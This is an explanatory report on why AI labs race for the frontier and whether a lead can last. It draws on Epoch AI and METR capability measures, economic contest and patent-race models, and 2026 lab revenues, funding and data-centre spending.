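# Why people and organisations race in fast-accelerating technology, and whether an early lead can last

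## What is a technology race, and what does it mean to be ahead?

A technology race is a contest in which the reward depends on finishing before rivals as well as on the quality of the work. A drug company that files second for a patent, for example, may get nothing for work as good as the first company's. A handful of companies now develop artificial intelligence (AI) as though they were in such a race, and the technology improves so fast that their ranking can change within weeks.

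The lead in AI changed hands in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many AI tests. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, from its rival Anthropic (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had tied with Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, which put Anthropic alone in first place. Such quick turnover is normal. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but by July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months (Epoch AI, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

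The prize in a race is whatever the winner gains over the others, which may be profit, market share, credit or power. An AI model is a program that learns its abilities from data. The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time, so it moves whenever someone finishes a better one. People in the industry call a company that develops frontier models a lab. Labs need compute, the chips and computing time used to train, test and run their models.

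### Three meanings of "ahead"

The capability gap is how much better the leader's technology is than the follower's on the same day. Suppose there are two labs, Alder and Birch. On 1 June, Alder's best model can finish programming jobs that take a skilled person 16 hours, and Birch's best can finish jobs that take 8 hours, so the capability gap is a factor of two.

Alder's time lead is how long Birch needs to reach what Alder has now, and the capability gap alone doesn't determine it. If Birch is already training a stronger model and will finish it in six weeks, the time lead is six weeks. If Birch has to wait a year for chips before it can start training, the time lead is more than a year, even though the capability gap on 1 June is the same.

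Meanwhile, Birch has 200 million users to Alder's 20 million, takes in five times the revenue and owns three times as many chips. Birch is far ahead in the market, so a customer or an investor might reasonably call it the leader, while an engineer would name Alder.

Anyone who claims that a lead will last has to specify which kind of lead they mean, because a company can gain one while losing another. Alder could widen its lead in capability in the same year that it loses half its users. Capability also covers several skills, and a model can lead in one but trail in another. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics scale but scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on the separate software engineering scale.

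### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at *x* and has a doubling time of *d* months reaches *x* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months, so each year's additions are about 2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5 times the previous year's.

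Steady growth adds the same amount in each period. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The table follows three imaginary technologies that can all handle one-hour tasks at the start and two-hour tasks after four months.

| Month | Steady: adds 1 hour every 4 months | Exponential: doubles every 4 months | Shrinking doubling time: each doubling takes 20% less time than the last |
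|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 17 hours |
| 16 | 5 hours | 16 hours | 148 hours |

At month 8, an observer with noisy data would have trouble telling the columns apart, but by month 16 the difference would be obvious. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before (4 months, then 3.2, then 2.56), so the total time never passes 20 months, however many doublings there are. Mathematically, the quantity becomes infinite at that point, though in any real technology something runs short first. The value of a head start depends greatly on which column AI belongs in, and for how long.

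### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people on them. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. They then gave the tasks to 13 models and, for each model, fitted a curve of its success rate against the time the task takes a person. Success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes through 50%.

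In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

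The "27 hours" figure describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure also refers to a 50% chance of success. In the 2025 data, horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter. The person in the comparison is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer. On some of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

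ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those timings could shift METR's time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the level. Some doublings may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed most of that easy range in 2023 and 2024, so if Fithian is right, the doublings since then have been harder.

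The larger complaint is that METR's original tasks leave out much of what real work involves. They are self-contained problems, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark, while real work often needs background knowledge or other people's cooperation and has no answer key. METR has also begun to test judgement, and models have done worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

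Figures from inside the labs support this. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out a job over many steps) finish 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such in-house data with METR-style horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability) that forecasters had extrapolated from index scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

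Naam also argues that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This is the more serious objection, because growth could still be exponential if the extrapolations had only the level wrong. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones but improved at a similar pace on both. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence against that finding, but it comes from the work that labs actually want done, which METR's tasks only approximate.

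### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI tests, or benchmarks, can no longer be used to rank the best models after one to three years, Epoch AI notes, because those models all score close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, with 41 in the version that Epoch AI described around the middle of 2026. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is by comparing the scores of models that have taken more than one. If models that answer 80% of an old maths test answer only 20% of a new one, the new test is harder, and a model that has never taken the old test can still be placed on the common scale. A model needs results from at least four benchmarks to receive a score.

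The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a score of 174 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Scores also shift a little when Epoch AI refits the whole scale to include new results, which is probably why Fable 5.1 stood at 164 when Astra overtook it and at 166 in October. A two-point gap between rivals is therefore weak evidence that one is ahead. Epoch AI has since adopted a new statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

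The index is most useful for showing how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI looked at 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and picked out the 17 that had set a new record. Two straight lines fitted those 17 scores better than one, with the bend in April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the bend and about 15 a year after it. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good mark.

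Linear gains on this index can correspond to exponential growth on another measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 8 points a year is a doubling about every seven months and 15 points a year is a doubling about every four months, close to METR's own figures of seven and 3.6 months. The figures match partly because the conversion came from comparing the two measures, but both series do show a speed-up around 2024.

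One bend, however, shortens the doubling time only once, and the right-hand column of the table applies only if it keeps shrinking. There is some sign of a further shortening. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

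Epoch AI's range for the size of the 2024 speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the analysis did not test whether a smooth curve would fit the data as well as a bend. In a separate study, Epoch AI found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The index can overrate models tuned to popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) do more of this tuning than others. It can also underrate a model that excels in one speciality. Neither the index nor the time horizon measures users, revenue or chips. METR's published horizons cover only public models, so a lab's unreleased models could give it a longer time lead than the chart suggests.

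### The competitors in December 2026

Three American companies are at or near the frontier: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with GPT, and Google with Gemini. How close Google is depends on the index. In October its Gemini 4 Argon tied Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, the closest Google had come to the top since February, but on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index it scored 50, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. The strongest Chinese developers are Moonshot, which makes Kimi, DeepSeek, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. They release many of their models with open weights, and the best of these on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Alibaba in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France also train large models, as do the makers of Grok, which began at the American company xAI. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's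 AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

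## Why does coming first pay so much?

A lead at the frontier of AI now lasts a few months at most, yet several companies spend heavily to get one. Economists studied similar contests in lobbying, elections and patents long before AI labs existed. In their models, it can make sense for rivals to spend most of what a prize is worth competing for it. How much they spend depends on how many rivals there are, how close together they are and what the losers get.

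### A contest for a prize

The simplest model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who wanted to know how much people would spend to win favours from a government. In this model, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two political parties that advertise before an election. A party that buys 60 of every 100 advertisements has a 60% chance of taking office.

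Suppose *N* companies compete for a prize worth *V*. One company spends *x*, its rivals spend *y* between them, and nobody gets a refund. The company's expected profit is *V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so it keeps spending until *V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² has fallen to 1. If the companies are all alike, then *y* = (*N* − 1)*x* and *x* + *y* = *Nx*. Substituting these gives *x* = *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*² for each company, and *V*(*N* − 1)/*N* in total. With a prize of 100, the results are:

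| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

In a larger field each company spends less, but the total climbs towards the full value of the prize.

Much of this spending cancels out. If two rivals each cut their spending from 25 to 10, both would still have an even chance of winning, and each would expect a profit of 40 instead of 25. But if one spends 10, the other can raise its expected profit to about 47 by spending about 22. So both have a reason to break any agreement to spend less, and without an agreement, each goes back to spending 25.

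Rivals spend even more when the larger effort is certain to win, as Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz assumed in a 1980 model. No fixed pair of bids is stable in that case, because a company that expects to lose would do better either to spend nothing or to bid slightly more than its rival. Companies therefore bid unpredictably, and Vickers (1985) gives the formula in *Patent Races and Market Structure*. With two rivals and a prize of 100, each picks an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. They spend 50 each on average, or 100 in total, which is twice what they spend in Tullock's contest. Their combined spending sometimes exceeds the prize.

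Dickson et al. note that people in laboratory contests routinely put in even more effort than Tullock's model predicts. Their explanation is that people care more about each extra dollar when the prize is small, so they compete harder relative to its value. If that is right, experiments with small prizes are weak evidence about companies that compete for billions.

Overconfidence is another possible cause. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) studies contestants who overestimate how much their own effort improves their chances. More overconfidence always attracts more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of contestants, a further increase lowers effort, presumably because contestants think a little work will be enough.

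### Racing towards an unknown date

Nobody knows when research will succeed, and *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) adds this uncertainty to the contest. Each company pays for its research at the start, and the amount determines its success rate, which is its constant chance of making the discovery in any given month while the search continues. A company's chance of being first is its success rate divided by the sum of everyone's, as in Tullock's contest.

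With more rivals, each company in Loury's model invests less, but the first discovery arrives sooner because more companies are looking. Each still invests more than would be best for the group, because it ignores how its own success reduces the others' chances. Too many companies also enter the race. If research at first becomes more productive as it grows in size, companies keep entering until expected profit falls to zero.

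Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in 1980 by having companies pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins, so the total cost depends on how long the race lasts. In their model, a company with success rate *x* and running costs *c*(*x*) has an expected profit of (*xV* − *c*(*x*))/(*r* + *X*), where *V* is the value of winning, *X* is the sum of all the companies' success rates, and *r* is the discount rate, the rate at which money loses value by arriving later.

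In one example, the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 10% a year and running costs are $50*x*² million a year. A success rate of 0.7 a year is roughly a 6% chance of success in any given month.

| | Success rate of each company | Yearly spending of each | Average wait for the discovery | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies that coordinate | 0.27 | $4 million | 22 months | $36 million |
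| Two companies that race | 0.70 | $24 million | 9 months | $30 million |
| Three companies that race | 0.81 | $33 million | 5 months | $19 million |

The two racers spend more than six times as fast as two companies that coordinate, and the discovery comes a little over a year sooner. Adding a third racer makes everyone spend faster still, the opposite of Loury's result. Yet each company pays for fewer months, so its average total bill falls from about $17 million to $13 million. As Vickers points out, the two models conflict less than they seem to, because one measures a single payment and the other a rate of spending.

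The racers overspend only from the companies' own point of view. If customers would gain much more from the discovery than the winner can charge them, society may well benefit from getting it a year sooner, even after counting the extra cost. Dasgupta and Stiglitz compared a free market with a planned economy and, according to Vickers, found that the market could have either too many research teams or too few. The claim that racing companies invest more than is best for everyone therefore also depends on the winner capturing most of the discovery's value.

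### Does the market leader try harder?

Often one of the rivals, the incumbent, already sells in the market. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that the incumbent has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because the new product would replace its old one. Suppose the old product will earn $60 million over its lifetime, and the new one would earn $100 million for whoever sells it alone. The incumbent would gain only $40 million by switching, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. If the research costs $70 million, only the newcomer will do it.

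Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982. Suppose the two companies will share the market if the newcomer gets the new product. Competition will lower prices, so the incumbent will earn $30 million and the newcomer $40 million. The incumbent will pay up to $70 million for the patent, the difference between earning $100 million alone and $30 million with a rival, while the newcomer will pay no more than $40 million. The incumbent can win by bidding slightly over $40 million, and may do so even if it has no plans to use the patent. Taking an opportunity early to keep a rival out is called pre-emption. The argument works whenever a monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together.

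Which argument applies depends on whether the incumbent can keep its $60 million by doing nothing. It can in Arrow's case, because nobody else threatens its market. In Gilbert and Newbery's case, a rival will take the opportunity if the incumbent doesn't, so the incumbent loses the $60 million either way.

The size of the improvement matters too. If the new product makes the old one worthless, the loser gets nothing, and both companies have $100 million at stake. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that in this case, when the date of discovery is uncertain, the newcomer tries harder. The incumbent is in less of a hurry because it earns money from the old product until somebody succeeds.

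The effect can be small. With the research costs from the earlier example and an incumbent that earns $6 million a year from its old product, the newcomer wins about 51% of the time. If the two would instead share the market after a newcomer's win, as in Gilbert and Newbery's case, the incumbent wins about 57% of the time. When luck affects the outcome, the company with the stronger incentive is more likely to win but can still lose.

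Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that a newcomer could win the patent and then sell it to the incumbent. A sale would raise their joint profits from $70 million to $100 million, so both would have reason to agree. The patent would then be worth its resale price to either company, and the better researcher would win the race. Gilbert and Newbery replied that if companies can trade patents, they can also trade the staff and equipment that produce them, so the incumbent could buy those and pre-empt the newcomer after all. Vickers sides with them in most cases, mainly because competition authorities would probably block a sale that created a monopoly.

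Pre-emption has a more serious weakness when a newcomer has several ways into the market. Suppose either of two patents would let it in, and each costs $40 million. The incumbent would have to spend $80 million to protect $70 million of profit, so it does better to let the newcomer enter. Vickers shows that each additional patent raises the cost of keeping the newcomer out by the same amount. If new opportunities appear every year, the incumbent has to keep paying to stay alone in the market.

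### When rivals can watch each other

The success rates in Loury's and Lee and Wilde's models depend only on what companies are doing now. A company that has worked for five years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that has just started, so nobody can be ahead. Vickers concludes that these are not, properly speaking, models of races. In 1985 he and Christopher Harris published a race model in which companies advance towards a finishing line and see each other's position before each move.

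The two imaginary labs, Alder and Birch, illustrate this reasoning. They take turns moving towards a discovery worth $100 million to whichever lab gets there first. Moving faster costs more per step: one step in a turn costs $10 million, two cost $40 million, three $90 million and four $160 million. Alder is three steps from the finish, Birch is four steps away, and it is Birch's turn.

Taking all four steps in one turn would cost Birch more than the prize. If it moves part of the way, Alder will finish immediately for $90 million and Birch will have wasted its money. Birch therefore gives up at once, and Alder, with no competitor left, takes its three steps one at a time for $30 million. If both had been three steps away, whichever moved first would have paid $90 million to finish in one turn. A one-step lead therefore removes the competition and cuts the winner's costs by two thirds.

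A firm may give up even when it is closer to the discovery than its rival. Suppose the discovery is worth $400 million to Birch, which could then afford six steps in a single turn. If Birch is five steps away and Alder is four, Alder gives up, because Birch would respond to any advance by finishing at once. In Harris and Vickers's model, the outcome depends on how highly each rival values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future, how efficient its research is and how far it has to go. An incumbent with more to lose may therefore deter a newcomer whose technology is closer to the goal.

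A follower has better prospects if the leader can't see its progress, because it can then stay in a race that it would otherwise abandon. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues modelled this in 1983, as Vickers recounts. In each period a company can take no steps, one step or two, and its rival finds out only afterwards. A follower two steps behind drops out, but a follower one step behind may gamble on speeding up if the finish is near enough. As the delay before each side sees the other's progress shrinks towards zero, the follower always drops out.

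In another of Fudenberg's models, research has two stages, and a company that is behind in the first may stay in the race because a lucky breakthrough could put it in front. Vickers extended this to three stages, let companies vary their effort throughout, and calculated how much effort each would make. In the table, effort is the rate at which a company completes stages, with the prize valued at 1. The chances of winning follow from these rates.

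| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

Companies work hardest when they are tied with one stage left, because whoever finishes next wins the whole prize. A company with one stage left and a rival two stages behind will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to hurry. Its rival also has little reason to hurry, because completing the next stage would still leave it behind. The rival never stops entirely, though, and one success followed by bad luck for the leader could let it catch up. The first company to complete a stage wins 77% of the time, even though the two start as equals.

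Most technologies involve a series of such races, and the winner of one may or may not have the advantage in the next. Vickers considered two companies that make the same product at different costs and compete for a new method that would cut costs further. If they compete on price, the low-cost company has more to gain from winning. Suppose it is already $2 a unit cheaper than its rival, and the new method would let either company produce for $1 a unit less than the leader does now. The leader would be $3 cheaper than its rival if it won, whereas the rival would be only $1 cheaper than the leader if the rival won. The leader therefore tends to win again and pull further ahead.

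When competition is milder, and the cost difference between two companies and the next improvement are both small, the company that is behind has more to gain than the leader, and the two tend to leapfrog each other. So fierce competition for customers can make a lead last longer, because it makes a small advantage worth more than being level.

Economists have begun to apply these models to AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest over arrival dates. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies adjust their speed as they watch each other. Both models include a shared risk of catastrophe.

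### How a small difference can win a whole market

Contest models take the size of the prize as given, but Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why the best performer can earn so much more than someone almost as good. Several mediocre performances don't add up to one excellent one, so customers want the best. Recordings and broadcasts also let one singer reach millions of people at little extra cost, which is impossible for a barber, who can cut only one person's hair at a time.

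Software also costs little to copy, so companies that compete on price can cut it almost to zero. Suppose two companies sell programs that check contracts, and one program saves each customer $100 a month while the other saves $95. Even if the company with the weaker program charges almost nothing, its rival can charge just under $5 a month and win every customer with a product that is only about 5% better.

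But the winner can't charge much more than $5, because that is all the difference is worth to customers. A company that is only slightly ahead may have nearly all the users but make only a modest profit from each. It earns more when its customers have more at stake. A lawyer who raises the chance of winning a case by one percentage point is worth $10,000 to a client with $1 million at stake, and $10 million to a client with $1 billion.

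Some products become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. For example, one messaging service might be worth $10 a month to a user and another $12, plus 10 cents for each of the user's contacts on the same service. Someone with 100 contacts, split evenly between the two, gets $15 of value from the first and $17 from the second, so they choose the second. As others do the same, its advantage grows until almost everyone has joined.

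If the first service came earlier and already has 70 of those contacts, it is worth $17 to the user, while its better rival is worth $15. The rival needs more than 40 of the 100 contacts to become the more attractive choice. Network effects can therefore magnify a small advantage in quality, or protect an inferior product that came first. They are weak where customers don't need to care what anyone else uses, or can easily use two products at once.

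Large companies can also spread fixed costs over more customers. If a product costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per customer to supply, a company with 100 million customers spends $11 per customer, while a company with 20 million spends $51. At a price of $20 per customer, the larger company makes $900 million and can pay for most of the next product out of its profits, while the smaller one loses $620 million. But this advantage comes from size, not from being early. If customers can switch easily, a newcomer with a better product can gain both the customers and the low costs.

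### What a first mover can keep

A first-mover advantage is a benefit of entering first that later entrants cannot easily get. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery sorted the mechanisms behind it into three groups.

Technological leadership includes both patents and experience. In many industries, unit costs fall as a company makes more of a product. If they fall by 20% with each doubling of total output, a company that has made 8,000 units has about half the unit costs of a newcomer that has made 1,000. The advantage lasts only while the knowledge stays inside the company. Competitors gain it from staff who leave, from published research and by taking products apart. These spillovers let them avoid paying the full cost of finding it themselves.

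An early entrant can also take scarce assets before others know what they are worth. It may sign contracts for raw materials, occupy the best locations, build enough capacity to make entry unattractive or fill gaps in its own product range. Vickers notes that a growing market eventually has room for another brand. An incumbent can profitably launch that brand before a newcomer could, because the incumbent is also protecting its monopoly. Gilbert and Newbery's argument about patents follows the same logic.

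Coming first can also pay because buyers have reasons not to switch. Switching may mean retraining staff, moving records or breaking a contract, so a later entrant has to offer a better product and also make up for those costs. Buyers who can't easily judge quality may also stay with the first brand that worked for them. If the product is cheap, the possible saving may not be worth the trouble of looking for another.

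Lieberman and Montgomery also describe disadvantages of going first, and pioneers have not always won. A later entrant can copy the pioneer's research, hire people it has trained and sell to customers who already understand the product. It can also avoid paying for failed designs by waiting to see which one buyers prefer. When technology or customers' needs change, the pioneer may be slow to respond because it has invested heavily in the old way of doing things. Arrow's argument applies here too, because the pioneer gives up existing profits when it replaces its product and a newcomer does not.

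## What pushes AI companies to race?

Tullock's contest ends when somebody wins, but AI labs compete for a new prize every few months, and success in one contest largely funds the next. A lab orders compute years before it needs it, trains a model, and sells access while that model is among the best. The revenue pays for more compute, both directly and by giving investors the confidence to put in more money. A lab that releases a disappointing model still owes money for the compute it has ordered, but has less to pay with.

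### How one model pays for the next

Data centres take years to build, so labs have to commit early. According to InterCapital, Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. In the same month, Google and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027 to 2031. By November, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion in total, mostly on compute, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

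That would be roughly $90 billion to $112 billion a year if spread evenly over eight to ten years. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports that Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion in November. So the company has promised to spend more each year, on average, than it now takes in. Only $70 billion falls due before September 2027, which gives it time to grow. It can also leave some contracts early. For example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

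Ordering too little compute is also expensive. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million because it had to pay more for compute at short notice.

The lab then has to sell its model. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's filing. These customers can move work to a rival's model as soon as they prefer it. As in Rosen's account of superstars, a lab can charge extra only for what its model does better than the next best option, and that advantage doesn't last. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the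 first half of 2026.

Results from the third quarter of 2026 suggest that revenue follows model quality. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% over the previous quarter as demand for its newer models picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Tsai 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to several Claude models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's run rate then jumped in the autumn, around the time that Claude Opus 5.5 caught up with Astra.

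But in the quarter when Anthropic was supposedly struggling, the two companies grew at nearly the same rate, and Anthropic added about $5.4 billion in revenue, compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion. Growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted anyway. OpenAI had also cut the price of its latest models to win business customers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). A better model probably speeds up a lab's growth, but a lab can fall slightly behind for a few months and still do very well.

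| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares |
| Run rate in autumn 2026 | $81 billion | About $50 billion |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable. In October OpenAI gave a run rate $20 billion below the one it had given investors a month earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). Axios reported that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026).

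Revenue on this scale still doesn't cover OpenAI's costs. It lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in during the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second. In 2025 it had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Parekh calculates that it spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is mostly an accounting effect. Investors held notes they could convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

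Outside investors cover the difference between what a lab earns and what it has to spend. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the most any company has raised in one. The shares sold for $83 each, and the company's valuation peaked at more than $2 trillion that day. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) adds that the shares closed at just over $97. At that price, the company was worth about $1.7 trillion, or roughly 21 times its annual revenue.

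Investors pay 21 times revenue only if they expect revenue to keep growing fast, and Anthropic needs better models to sustain that growth. Investors also compare the labs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) predicted that investors would use Anthropic's profit margin as a benchmark when pricing OpenAI's shares, which OpenAI is likely to sell in 2027. A strong year for Anthropic can therefore make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, even if OpenAI's own results don't change.

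### The money behind the data centres

Most of the data centres belong to a few large companies that rent out compute or use it themselves, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, has grown about eightfold since 2020. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these figures:

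| Year | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | About $1.1 trillion |

Epoch AI similarly projects $770 billion for 2026, based on a trend that had predicted first-quarter spending to within 1%. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out private companies and most of the rest of the world. Goldman Sachs adjusted for both and estimated that AI investment worldwide would reach $1 trillion in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States.

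Spending forecasts have risen quickly. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc (2025) reported that analysts expected the five companies to spend just over $600 billion in 2026. The increase since then could be due to each company responding to its rivals' budgets, but they may all have seen the same rise in demand.

These companies used to pay for such investment out of their profits. By late 2025, their planned spending and payouts to shareholders together exceeded the cash they expected to generate, so they began to borrow more. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach cites a projection that Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, would fall from $73 billion to about $8 billion in 2026.

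Some cloud companies also own shares in the labs that rent from them. When Anthropic promised to spend $100 billion with Amazon, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main shareholders. If a lab fails to raise its next round of funding, such a supplier loses both a major customer and the value of its stake in the lab, so it has good reason to keep the lab in the race.

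### Is it riskier to invest too little?

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. He said Alphabet could use any excess equipment elsewhere in the company. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar argument on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw more risk in building too slowly and missing the arrival of superintelligence.

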